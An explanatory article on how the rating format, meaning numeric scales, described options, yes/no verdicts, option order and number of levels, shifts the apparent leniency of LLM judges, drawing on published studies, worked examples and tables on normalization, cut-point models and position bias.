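# How the rating format changes the leniency of LLM judges

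## Rating formats and the meaning of leniency

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to rate or classify a text, usually another model's answer. Developers use LLM judges to compare systems and filter training data because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

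That figure concerns which answer is better, but a judge can pick the right winner from every pair and still score both answers too high. Its scores depend partly on the rating format, meaning the range or options the judge is given, their labels and descriptions, and the way the analyst reads off the result. Leniency, which some authors call optimism, is a tendency to judge answers better than a reference does. The reference may be a human rating, a verified answer or some other standard. The opposite tendency is severity.

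### One answer in four formats

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides judging prompts into four kinds: those that ask for a score, a yes/no verdict, a comparison of two answers, or a choice from a list. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases. The chatbot correctly explains that people on Earth see a changing share of the Moon's sunlit half, but it says the cycle takes 27 days instead of about 29.5. The table gives invented but plausible verdicts on this answer.

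| Format | Instruction to the judge | Response | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct numerical scoring | Rate the answer from 0 to 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice judgement | Choose: useless, poor, fair, good (right apart from a slip), excellent | Good | 0.75 |
| Yes/no verdict | Is this answer acceptable? | Yes | 1.00 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, this answer or that one? | This one | None |

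In direct numerical scoring, the judge writes a number within a stated range and sees no list of described options. In multiple-choice judgement, it picks from a list of labelled or described options. Many real prompts fall in between. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) told the judge to give an integer from 1 to 5 and supplied a rubric with a written description of each score, so each number stood for a described option.

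Even with the same rating options, the score can depend on how the analyst reads the judge's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the analyst can take the most likely score or average the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the first method produces a score of 4 and the second produces 4.4. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, point out that such weighting would make even a yes/no verdict effectively continuous.

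Pairwise comparison has no absolute level, so leniency is a problem only for the three formats that do. A pairwise comparison produces a winner and a loser even when both answers are bad or both are excellent. An analyst can turn many comparisons into a win rate, but Gondara and colleagues note that the best answer in a weak group can then score as high as the best answer in a strong one. A pairwise judge may favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, but its verdicts cannot show that it rates answers too generously overall. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

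### Putting scores on one range

A 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 are not directly comparable. The usual remedy is normalization, which Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, write as

z = (r − min) / (max − min),

where r is the raw score and min and max are the ends of the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and so does +1 on a scale from −2 to +2. For a yes/no verdict, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Subtracting the minimum matters. An analyst who simply divides by the maximum turns 4 out of 5 into 0.80 and the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, into 0.20. The 1–5 scale then looks more lenient than a 0–100 scale because of the arithmetic alone.

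The formula treats all steps as equal. With described options, this is the analyst's assumption, since the distance from "fair" to "good" may not equal that from "good" to "excellent". For this reason, Jo and colleagues treat ratings on such scales as ordered categories. A gap between the average of a set of labels and the average of a set of free numbers therefore reflects both the analyst's choice of spacing and the judge's behaviour.

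A level shift is a change in the average normalized score when only the format changes. It can occur without changing the ranking of the judged items, for example if every score rises by 0.10. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared judges rather than formats and kept the main prompt the same, but it shows how large a difference in level correlations can miss. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Correlation doesn't reveal such a gap because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The gap may be harmless if the essays are only ranked, but it affects who passes if there is a pass mark.

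With pass marks or categories, a small shift in score can also matter more than a large one. Jo and colleagues give the example of a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, divided into three equal categories. A shift from 0.30 to 0.36 moves a text from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while a shift from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves it in the top category.

### Three measures with one name

Confusion over what "leniency" means is older than language models. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) traced "lenient" to a 1929 article on raters who scored well above the midpoint of the scale, and "severe" to a 1931 article. In more than twenty articles from 1975 to 1977, they found four conceptual definitions of leniency or severity and three ways of calculating it. The most popular calculation still compared the average rating with the midpoint. Saal and colleagues objected that this assumes average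 performance is middling, even though employers try to select and train staff to perform better than that. The same objection applies to LLM judges, since a good model's answers deserve an average rating above the midpoint.

Research on LLM judges uses the word for at least three quantities.

- *A higher mean than under another format.* This is a level shift, and it needs no reference. It shows that one format yields higher scores than another without showing which is closer to the truth.
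- *A positive signed difference from the reference.* The analyst subtracts the reference score from the judge's score for each item and averages the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, call this quantity bias. Because positive and negative differences cancel, a bias of zero can hide large errors on single items.
- *The share of errors that are false acceptances.* For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the proportion of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer.

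The first two can give opposite results. If human raters average 0.75 on a set of answers, and a judge averages 0.60 in one format and 0.70 in another, the second format is more lenient than the first but still severe relative to the human average.

The error share should be read alongside sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge grades the same 100 answers under two different prompts, and 80 of the answers are actually correct.

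| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 81% | 78% |
| False acceptances as a share of errors | 1 of 1 (100%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |

Prompt A is more lenient on all three measures. Its mean is higher, that mean exceeds the true figure of 80%, and its only error is a false acceptance. Yet a wrong answer is ten times as likely to be accepted under prompt B. The error share measures the balance between false acceptances and false rejections, not how many there are. It exceeds one half exactly when the judge accepts more answers than the reference does, so it has the same direction as the signed difference, but its size can mislead.

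Sensitivity and specificity also explain why the same judge can overstate the accuracy of a weak system and understate that of a strong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a system's answers are correct, this judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, or 60% overall. If 90% are correct, it accepts 84%. The judge overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher. An analyst can correct for this after calibration, which means estimating the judge's error rates on items with known reference labels.

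All of this applies only when a high score means a good answer. On a toxicity scale, a high score is harsh. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that LLM judges rated toxicity higher than humans did on a scale from −3 to 3, so the judges' positive bias made them more severe towards the texts. On a scale of political leaning from left to right, a higher score is neither lenient nor harsh.

### A model with cut points

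A simple model can explain why the format changes the level of a judge's ratings even when the answer and the judge's competence stay the same. In this model, the judge first forms an internal estimate of the answer's quality, between 0 and 1. The format then divides that range at certain cut points, and the judge's response depends on which interval the estimate falls in.

Psychologists have long used a probabilistic version of this idea for test answers and human ratings. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, a method for combining the ratings of several LLM judges, applies a form that the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969:

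P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ).

Here θ is the latent quality of the item, on a scale without fixed ends, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality, and when it is near zero, the ratings are almost unrelated to quality. Each threshold βₖ is the cut point for one step up the scale. When αθ equals βₖ, the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or higher. A lenient judge has low thresholds, so it gives even mediocre items high ratings. Ahn gives each judge its own thresholds, and a study of formats would let them vary by format too.

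A related model, in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), splits each threshold into parts. One term is the rater's overall severity, which moves every threshold by the same amount. Another is the difficulty of each step, such as from 3 to 4. By analogy, a new format could make a judge more lenient at every step, or only make the top rating easier to reach.

Fitted cut points are less regular than in theory. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted models of this family to LLM ratings of hateful and insulting language and found steps out of order on several scales, which suggests that the judges did not use the levels as a regular progression. Judges may also leave some levels unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes judges that in effect use only three of the five available points. If those three are 3, 4 and 5, no normalized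 score falls below 0.50.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for evidence of the inner estimate inside five open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They traced the components that matter when a model rates items from 1 to 5 and when it classifies the same items, for example as yes or no. The two tasks shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, and then separate branches produced the number or the word. The researchers then recorded the activity of the shared components during a top rating and inserted it into a classification prompt that would otherwise have produced a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict turned positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it turned positive in at most a quarter of cases on any task, and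 in Gemma-3-27B the rate ranged from zero to 97% depending on the task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches, but they acknowledge that the shared activity may itself depend on the format in those cases. The idea that models form a shared estimate and then convert it to the required format therefore has good support in one model and partial support in the others.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used probes, small statistical models that predict expert ratings from a judge's internal activity. When Gemma 3 judged the coherence of news summaries, agreement with the experts was 0.50 for its reported scores and 0.68 for a probe's predictions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The probes did better in most comparisons. Part of the gain may come from training, since a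 probe that learns from expert ratings also learns where experts draw the lines between scores. That would fit the cut-point model well, because it would mean that the judge's activity holds the information but its cut points are in the wrong places.

For the answer about the Moon, we assume that the judge's inner estimate is 0.78 and that each format rounds to the nearest available level. A 0–100 scale has 101 levels, but LLM judges favour round numbers. Gondara and colleagues found that between 75% and 99.6% of scores on such a scale, depending on the judge, were multiples of five. The next table adds a weak answer with an estimate of 0.22.

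| Levels in use | Strong answer (0.78) | Weak answer (0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 in steps of five | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Five equally spaced levels | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three levels | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two levels (yes/no) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With three levels, the cutoff between the middle and top levels is 0.75, so 0.78 just reaches the top. The two coarsest formats make the judge look generous towards the strong answer and harsh towards the weak one, although its opinion of each answer is the same in every row. With five levels, the judge looks slightly harsh towards the strong answer and slightly generous towards the weak one, so coarseness alone does not determine whether a format raises or lowers a given answer's score.

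Over a whole set of answers, the format's effect on the average depends on how good the answers are. Take five answers with estimates of 0.55, 0.65, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.92, which average 0.75. Steps of five and five equal levels both preserve that average. Three levels raise it to 0.80, and a yes/no verdict raises it to 1.00 and erases the ranking, because all five answers pass. Five weak answers with estimates equally far below 0.5 would all fail. If a set holds strong and weak answers in equal measure, the upward and downward shifts cancel and the average hardly changes. Real sets may well be unbalanced. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings of single answers by twelve judge models crowded near the top of the scale, but those ratings had already passed through a format, so they are only indirect evidence about the estimates behind them.

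The same arithmetic can explain verdicts that look contradictory. Feldhus and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when the prompt asked for a yes/no verdict on the same pair. An inner estimate of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 would round to 3 with five levels and to "No" with two.

The worked figures are illustrative. They assume that cut points lie halfway between levels and that the format doesn't change the judge's estimate, and real judges may break both assumptions. A judge that answers yes only to flawless work has its single cut point near 1, so it would reject the answer about the Moon that it scores at 80 out of 100. The wording of a format may also change the estimate by telling the judge what to look for. Haldar and colleagues used a fluency rubric that asked for text without formatting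 problems, but every summary in their data was in lower case, and the judges' fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict. Only experiments that keep the answers fixed and vary the format can show which way a given judge moves, and by how much.

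## A free number against a choice among described options

Replacing a free number with a list of described options can change five things at once:

- *Numerals or words.* The judge may write "good" instead of 75.
- *The number of levels.* A typical list has between three and seven, far fewer than a 0–100 scale.
- *Descriptions.* Each option comes with wording about what earns it. A bare numerical range leaves that to the judge.
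- *Order.* A list runs from worst to best or from best to worst. A free number has no list.
- *Reading off the result.* The analyst may take a written number at face value but average over the probabilities of the options.

In the closest thing to a direct test, LLM judges were stricter when giving a free number than when choosing among described options. The gap was less than one point on a 100-point scale, and the two prompts differed in more than their format. A gap in this direction is natural to expect, because few answers seem to deserve 100 out of 100 while many are "very good".

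### Numbers and options on the same answers

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had ten LLMs judge the same set of about 32,000 responses, which 63 AI systems had written to 500 difficult instructions. In one format, the judge gave a score from 0 to 100. In another, it chose among "very bad", "bad", "mediocre", "good" and "very good", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5. They then ranked the 63 systems and compared this ranking with one based on human votes.

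Both formats agreed with the human ranking better than two alternatives: the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was good, and a comparison with a fixed model's response. Of the seven LLMs among the ten best judges, three did best with numbers and two with the worded labels.

The labels made the judges more decisive, meaning that a stronger system beat a weaker one more often than in human votes. Ties may explain part of this, because five labels produce more ties than a 0–100 scale, and Gera and colleagues left ties out of their win rates. Suppose a judge using the 0–100 scale scores system A higher on 70 of 100 instructions and system B higher on 30. If 40 close cases, 22 of them won by A, become ties on the five-label scale, A wins 48 of the remaining 60. Its win rate rises from 70% to 80%, although the judge's opinion of the responses hasn't changed.

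These results do not show which format is more lenient, because a ranking does not depend on the average score. But Gera and colleagues released the 1.5 million scores behind their benchmark, so anyone could compute the difference in average score between formats.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured leniency more directly in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, as part of an evaluation of their own grading method. The LLM DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded 998 short answers to general-knowledge questions, twice in each format. In the format with options, it chose among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each with a description, such as "a mostly satisfactory answer with a limited defect" for 0.75. In the free format, it gave any number from 0 to 1, and the prompt described only the two ends and defined the values in between as partial correctness. Human annotators checked 400 of the answers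 against the facts and judged 384 of them clearly correct or incorrect.

| Average score | Five described options | Free number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| Incorrect answers | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| Correct answers, judge also sees a factual note | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Incorrect answers, judge also sees a factual note | about 0.067 | about 0.066 |

When the judge chose among described options instead of giving a free number, it scored correct answers 0.008 higher and incorrect answers 0.009 higher, so the average would rise by just under 0.01 whatever the mix of answers. The judge was still harsher than the annotators in both formats. Its average score was about 0.56 in each, while about 64% of the answers were correct after weighting for how the researchers had sampled them.

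Most of that severity came from the list of accepted answers shown to the judge rather than the format. The judge marked down correct answers that the list omitted. When Feng and colleagues added a short note of facts from Wikipedia, correct answers scored higher in both formats, and the gap between the formats shrank to 0.003 or less.

Even the small original gap is hard to attribute to the format. The free-number prompt had extra rules about partial credit, such as one that denied credit for naming the wrong person from the right general category, and these rules could lower scores by themselves. Feng and colleagues also give no confidence interval for the difference between the two judges, since they were comparing each with their own method. Both judges answered with a numeral, so the experiment did not test words against numerals.

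### Which part of the format each study varies

Other experiments change fewer components, so they can show whether a component matters, but not how much it contributes to the difference between giving a free number and choosing a described option.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether the numbers themselves affect ratings. The researchers kept the description of each level but reversed the numbering, so that the best level had the lowest number, and then converted the ratings back. A judge that followed only the descriptions would give the same ratings as before, apart from the random variation between two runs of the same prompt. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original ratings was never better than in a plain repeat, and the change affected every judge to some extent. The numbers therefore affect ratings even when every level has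 a description. Agreement does not show whether the ratings went up or down.

Li and colleagues replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals and kept the rubric. Correlations with reference scores rose for some judges and fell for others. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varies only the numerical range and finds that normalized scores still change.

The best evidence on descriptions comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who tested each of four numerical scales with three prompts. The longest prompt explained the scale values in detail. On toxicity, the average size of the bias fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, on a scale from 1 to 7. On sentiment, the prompt made almost no difference. The longest prompt also contained scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples, so the descriptions may account for only part of the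 drop.

| Comparison | Numerals or words | Number of levels | Descriptions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gera and colleagues: 0–100 or five labels | Changed | Changed | Labels added | List added |
| Feng and colleagues: free 0–1 or five options | Same | Changed | More added | List added |
| *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* | Numbers reassigned | Same | Same | Numbering reversed |
| Li and colleagues: digits, letters or Roman numerals | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
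| Vaugrante and Hagendorff: short or long prompt | Same | Same | Added, with examples | Same |

None of these comparisons isolates the difference between a free number and a list of described options. Gera and colleagues and Feng and colleagues at least read the judge's answer the same way in both formats, because the judge always writes it out.

A cleaner experiment would change one component at a time. It could first ask the judge for any number from 0 to 100, then add descriptions of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 while still allowing any number. Any change in the average would be due to the descriptions. Restricting the judge to the five described numbers would then show the effect of fewer levels, and removing the numbers would show the effect of words alone.

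### Three, five and seven described levels

The most detailed evidence on lists of described options comes from typed decision models, which are closely related to LLM judges. A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. Most of these models are LLMs fine-tuned to return probabilities (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). For example, Perplexity Decider is the LLM Qwen3.8-27B with a different output stage.

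Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested Perplexity Decider and two others, Jev from the company TypeSafe and Clef Flash from Cloudflare. Each model rated 1,500 texts on each of three tasks:

- *Relevance.* How well does a summary select the important content of an article? The native scale, which follows the human ratings in the dataset, had five levels from "very low relevance" to "very high relevance".
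- *Helpfulness.* How helpful is a response to a user's request? The native scale had five levels, each with a description of a sentence or so.
- *Humour.* How funny is a headline after someone has replaced one word? The native scale had four levels: "not funny", "slightly funny", "moderately funny" and "funny".

Agrawal and Mamidi then repeated the ratings with three-level and seven-level verbal scales. They normalized all scores, so a shift of one point in the next table is one hundredth of the scale. The figures in brackets are rank correlations with the native scores, where 1 means the order of the texts did not change.

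| Task and new scale | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, three levels | +5.9 (0.982) | +7.9 (0.908) | +1.1 (0.985) |
| Relevance, seven levels | +2.6 (0.992) | −0.7 (0.938) | +0.7 (0.990) |
| Helpfulness, three levels | +2.2 (0.990) | +4.7 (0.980) | +0.8 (0.995) |
| Helpfulness, seven levels | +1.4 (0.996) | −1.7 (0.984) | +0.8 (0.996) |
| Humour, three levels | −2.8 (0.963) | −3.5 (0.984) | −6.8 (0.988) |
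| Humour, seven levels | −7.6 (0.973) | −5.2 (0.978) | −3.7 (0.984) |

Chance can't explain these shifts, because their 95% confidence intervals extend at most about 0.3 points in either direction. Changing the scale affected scores more than claiming that a human or an AI had written the text, which moved them by at most 1.6 points. In some cases, changing the scale had less effect than invented feedback. Telling the models that earlier readers had rated a text highly rather than poorly raised scores by 3 to 21 points.

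Jev ranked the texts in nearly the same order on every scale, with correlations between 0.963 and 0.996. Clef was less stable on relevance, with correlations between 0.903 and 0.938. The lowest came from a list with the native five levels in reverse order.

The relevance data also show how a shift between formats relates to leniency against a human reference. The human average was 0.721.

| Average relevance score | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
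|---|---|---|---|
| Native scale, five levels | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| Three levels | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.671 |
| Three levels, difference from human average | +0.121 | +0.123 | −0.050 |

Jev and Clef were already lenient, and the three-level scale made them more so. Perplexity Decider also gave higher scores on that scale but remained more severe than the human raters. How lenient or severe a judge appears also depends on which raters it is compared with, because the experts averaged 0.693 and the crowd workers 0.737.

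On humour, the new scales lowered scores and brought them closer to the human ratings. The average error on individual headlines fell in all six cases, by 1.0 to 5.4 points. On relevance, however, the three-level scale increased the error by 4.0 points for Jev, 4.8 for Clef and 0.1 for Perplexity Decider.

These results do not compare numbers with options, since every scale was a list of verbal levels. The models can also return a choice instead of a score, but Agrawal and Mamidi used this function to compare two texts, which gives no absolute level. The sizes of the shifts also may not carry over to ordinary LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine established bias tests, all using pairwise comparisons, on eight typed decision models and found them more biased than LLM judges of 2026.

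### Can rounding explain the opposite signs?

Using three levels raised relevance scores and lowered humour scores for all three models. In the cut-point model, three levels round estimates above 0.75 up to 1 and those just below 0.75 down to 0.5. If most summaries are very relevant and most headlines are only moderately funny, this rounding could raise relevance scores and lower humour scores without any change in the judges' underlying estimates.

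The published figures for relevance allow a rough check. The check assumes that the native scores are the model's inner estimates, that they follow a bell curve, and that each rounds to the nearest of the three levels. Agrawal and Mamidi report the width of the range that holds the middle 80% of the scores, which determines the width of the curve.

| Relevance, five levels to three | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
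|---|---|---|---|
| Average native score | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| Width of the middle 80% of native scores | 0.347 | 0.201 | 0.192 |
| Shift that rounding predicts, in points | +1.5 | +2.3 | −10.3 |
| Observed shift, in points | +5.9 | +7.9 | +1.1 |

Rounding would shift the scores for Jev and Clef in the direction observed, but the observed shifts are more than three times as large as the predicted ones. For Perplexity Decider, rounding would lower the scores substantially, but they rose slightly. A lopsided distribution would change these predictions, so the check is not conclusive.

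A more basic problem with the rounding explanation is that these models do not have to pick a level. They return the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. A model with an estimate of 0.66 can give the middle level a probability of 0.68 and the top level 0.32, which again averages to 0.66. If the models always spread their probabilities this way, the number of levels would not affect the average. But in the experiment by Gera and colleagues, the probabilities for a yes/no question were mostly very close to 0 or 1, which is nearly the same as rounding.

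Humour is harder to check because Agrawal and Mamidi give no average scores for it. They report that 59% of Jev's native humour scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so its median must lie there too. Rounding to three levels would move all of these scores to 0.5 with little effect on the average, which is consistent with Jev's small fall of 2.8 points. The result on the seven-level scale is harder to explain by rounding. Finer steps should preserve the average better, yet Jev's scores fell by 7.6 points, its largest shift on any of the new scales.

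A change in the descriptions fits the humour results better. For relevance and helpfulness, Agrawal and Mamidi changed only the wording of the levels between the lowest and the highest. For humour they also changed the top level, from "funny" to "very funny" on the three-level scale and "extremely funny" on the seven-level scale. A headline that is just funny gets the full score on the native scale but not on the others, which would explain why humour scores fell in all six cases. The fall was larger with "extremely funny" than with "very funny" for Jev and Clef, but smaller for Perplexity Decider.

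The number of levels seems to matter when the humour task is excluded. On relevance and helpfulness, three levels raised the average in all six cases, while seven levels raised it in four and lowered it in two. But the middle descriptions changed along with the number of levels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Why numbers might be strict and options generous

One proposed explanation for why free numbers are stricter than described options is that judges avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), on the use of LLMs to score clinical material, cites earlier studies in which LLM judges' ratings clustered towards the middle. If a judge gives a flawless answer 95 out of 100 but chooses the top option, "excellent", from a list, the free number is stricter by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Avoiding the ends would also raise the scores of terrible answers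 from 0 to 5 out of 100, so it could make free numbers stricter on average only if most answers were good. For the explanation to work, judges would also have to avoid the ends less when choosing from a list. Researchers have observed judges avoiding extreme ratings, but it is conjecture that this explains the difference between the two formats.

Free numbers can also be high. In the experiment from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the better of two responses often scored above 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (0.78 after normalization), and the worse one scored only slightly lower. Without a reference for the responses' absolute quality, these scores don't prove that the judges were too lenient, but they are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid high numbers.

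A second proposal is that judges fall back on habitual values when they give a number. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes work by Licht and colleagues (2025), who asked LLMs to rate political texts and found that the numbers bunched around a few favourites. Gondara and colleagues estimate that a 0–100 scale is equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Jo and colleagues found that scores gathered at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. The bunching is well established, but it could make a judge either stricter or more lenient. A judge that writes 85 for every answer it considers worth between 82 and 93 will usually be too strict, while one that writes 90 for answers worth between 80 and 91 will usually be too generous. It is a conjecture that the favourites tend to lie below the judge's real estimates. Lists may have the same problem, since Gera and colleagues found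 that judges also concentrated on particular labels.

Where described options produce higher scores than a free number, the most promising explanation is that the top description is easy to meet. An answer that is good apart from a slip can earn the full score if the list ends at "good", but may earn 0.75 if the list continues to "excellent". In Agrawal and Mamidi's humour ratings, scores were lower for every model when the top level was more demanding. This only partly tests the explanation, because the number of levels changed at the same time.

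Feng and colleagues used a yes/no judge, which they told to give 1 only to complete and accurate answers and 0 to partly correct ones. Incorrect answers averaged 0.027 and correct answers 0.802, both lower than with the five options. A short list can therefore be strict if its best option is demanding. No study described here has varied only the top option's description and compared the results with a free number, so its contribution to the difference between the two formats is still conjecture.

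Coarse steps are the other suggested source of leniency. When a scale loses the level "high relevance", a summary that would have earned it has to move down to the middle or up to the top. The average rose in the audit by Agrawal and Mamidi, which suggests that more summaries moved up, or at least that the models shifted more probability upwards. *Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a possible reason. When LLM judges were unsure whether an answer was correct, they tended to accept it, and small models did so more than large ones. A similar tendency on a three-level scale would explain why even Perplexity Decider's relevance scores rose where rounding predicts a fall. Agrawal and Mamidi did not test whether doubt was the cause, or compare the coarser scales with free numbers.

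Judges may also choose an option more often simply because it is listed. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave GPT-4o questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas. In preliminary tests, the model was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt explicitly offered neutrality. By analogy, a list that includes "mediocre" might lead to more middling ratings than a numerical scale that allows 50 but doesn't mention it. This is again conjecture for ratings of quality. If it holds, listing options would make ratings stricter or more generous depending on which levels the list contains.

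## The order and labels of the options

When a rubric describes each score, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, with options usually listed from "Score 1: very poor" to "Score 5: excellent". A judge biased towards the last option will then award a 5 more often than the answers deserve, and it will look lenient. If the list runs from 5 down to 1, the same bias favours the lowest score and makes the judge look severe.

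A judge that scores a single answer can still have a position preference, as pairwise judges do, because the rating options are listed in some order. Ordinary scores do not reveal this preference. If the highest score is listed last and a judge picks it for 40% of answers, the judge may favor the last position, or the answers may be excellent.

### Ten orders for five scores

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated these explanations by changing the order in which the scores were listed. They rotated the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 one step at a time (2, 3, 4, 5, 1, then 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and so on) to get five orders, and did the same with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 to get five more. Each score keeps its description and appears in every position exactly twice across the ten lists. A judge that gives an answer a 4 in all ten lists therefore picks each position twice. Without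 position bias, a judge picks each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the answers are.

Six open-weight judges rated news summaries from the dataset SummEval, human-written stories from HANNA, and chatbot responses from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. The table shows how often they chose the first and last positions on two of the four datasets.

| Judge | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | Vicuna Bench, first | Vicuna Bench, last |
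|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 19.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 20.6% | 25.1% |

Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B had opposite position biases on the same prompts. Gemma-3-27B chose the last position nearly three times as often as the first on SummEval, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often. The direction of the bias was the same across datasets for the two most biased judges, but Gemma-3-12B favored the last position on SummEval and the first on Vicuna Bench.

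To measure the strength of the preference, Xu and colleagues fitted a model in which the attraction of an option is the sum of three terms:

u = γ + β + α.

Here γ is how well a score fits the particular text, β is the judge's general tendency to choose that score in any position, and α is the effect of the option's position. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^u. The standard deviation of α across positions was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.40 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. Raising α by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of the option in that position by about 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2 respectively. Leaving α out made the fit significantly worse in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

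The term β corresponds to leniency in the everyday sense, since a judge with a high β for 4 and 5 gives generous scores whatever order the options are in. If the options are never reordered, each score always appears in the same position, so an analyst cannot tell β from α.

Judges also favored certain positions in shorter and longer lists. Xu and colleagues compared rubrics with two, three, five and nine levels. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge picks all positions equally often and 1 when it always picks the same one. For five of the six judges, bias was lowest with three or five levels. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.172, which corresponds to choosing one position about 59% of the time.

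For Gemma-3-27B, V rose from 0.114 with five levels to 0.220 with nine. Part of this rise comes from a change in the data, because the nine-level average covers only HANNA and SummEval, where the judge was already more biased with five levels. On those two datasets, the published counts give a five-level figure of about 0.15, so the increase is closer to 50% than to 100%.

Changes to the prompt helped little. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the average spread of α at 99% of its original size, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 92%. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased it to 121%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, helped most, cutting the spread to 66%.

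### From position to leniency

Xu and colleagues do not report how the average score differs between a list from 1 to 5 and a list from 5 to 1. The effect on leniency is therefore inferred from their position rates, assuming that the preference they measured across ten orders also holds for these two.

In a hypothetical example, a judge is undecided between 4 and 5 for a strong answer, and between 1 and 2 for a weak one. Without a position preference, it would choose each candidate score half the time. If the favoured position doubled the weight of its option, and that option were one of the two candidates, the judge would choose it two times in three.

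| Judge and list | Strong answer, average score | Weak answer, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference, either list | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Favours the last position, 1 to 5 | 4.67 | 1.50 |
| Favours the last position, 5 to 1 | 4.50 | 1.33 |
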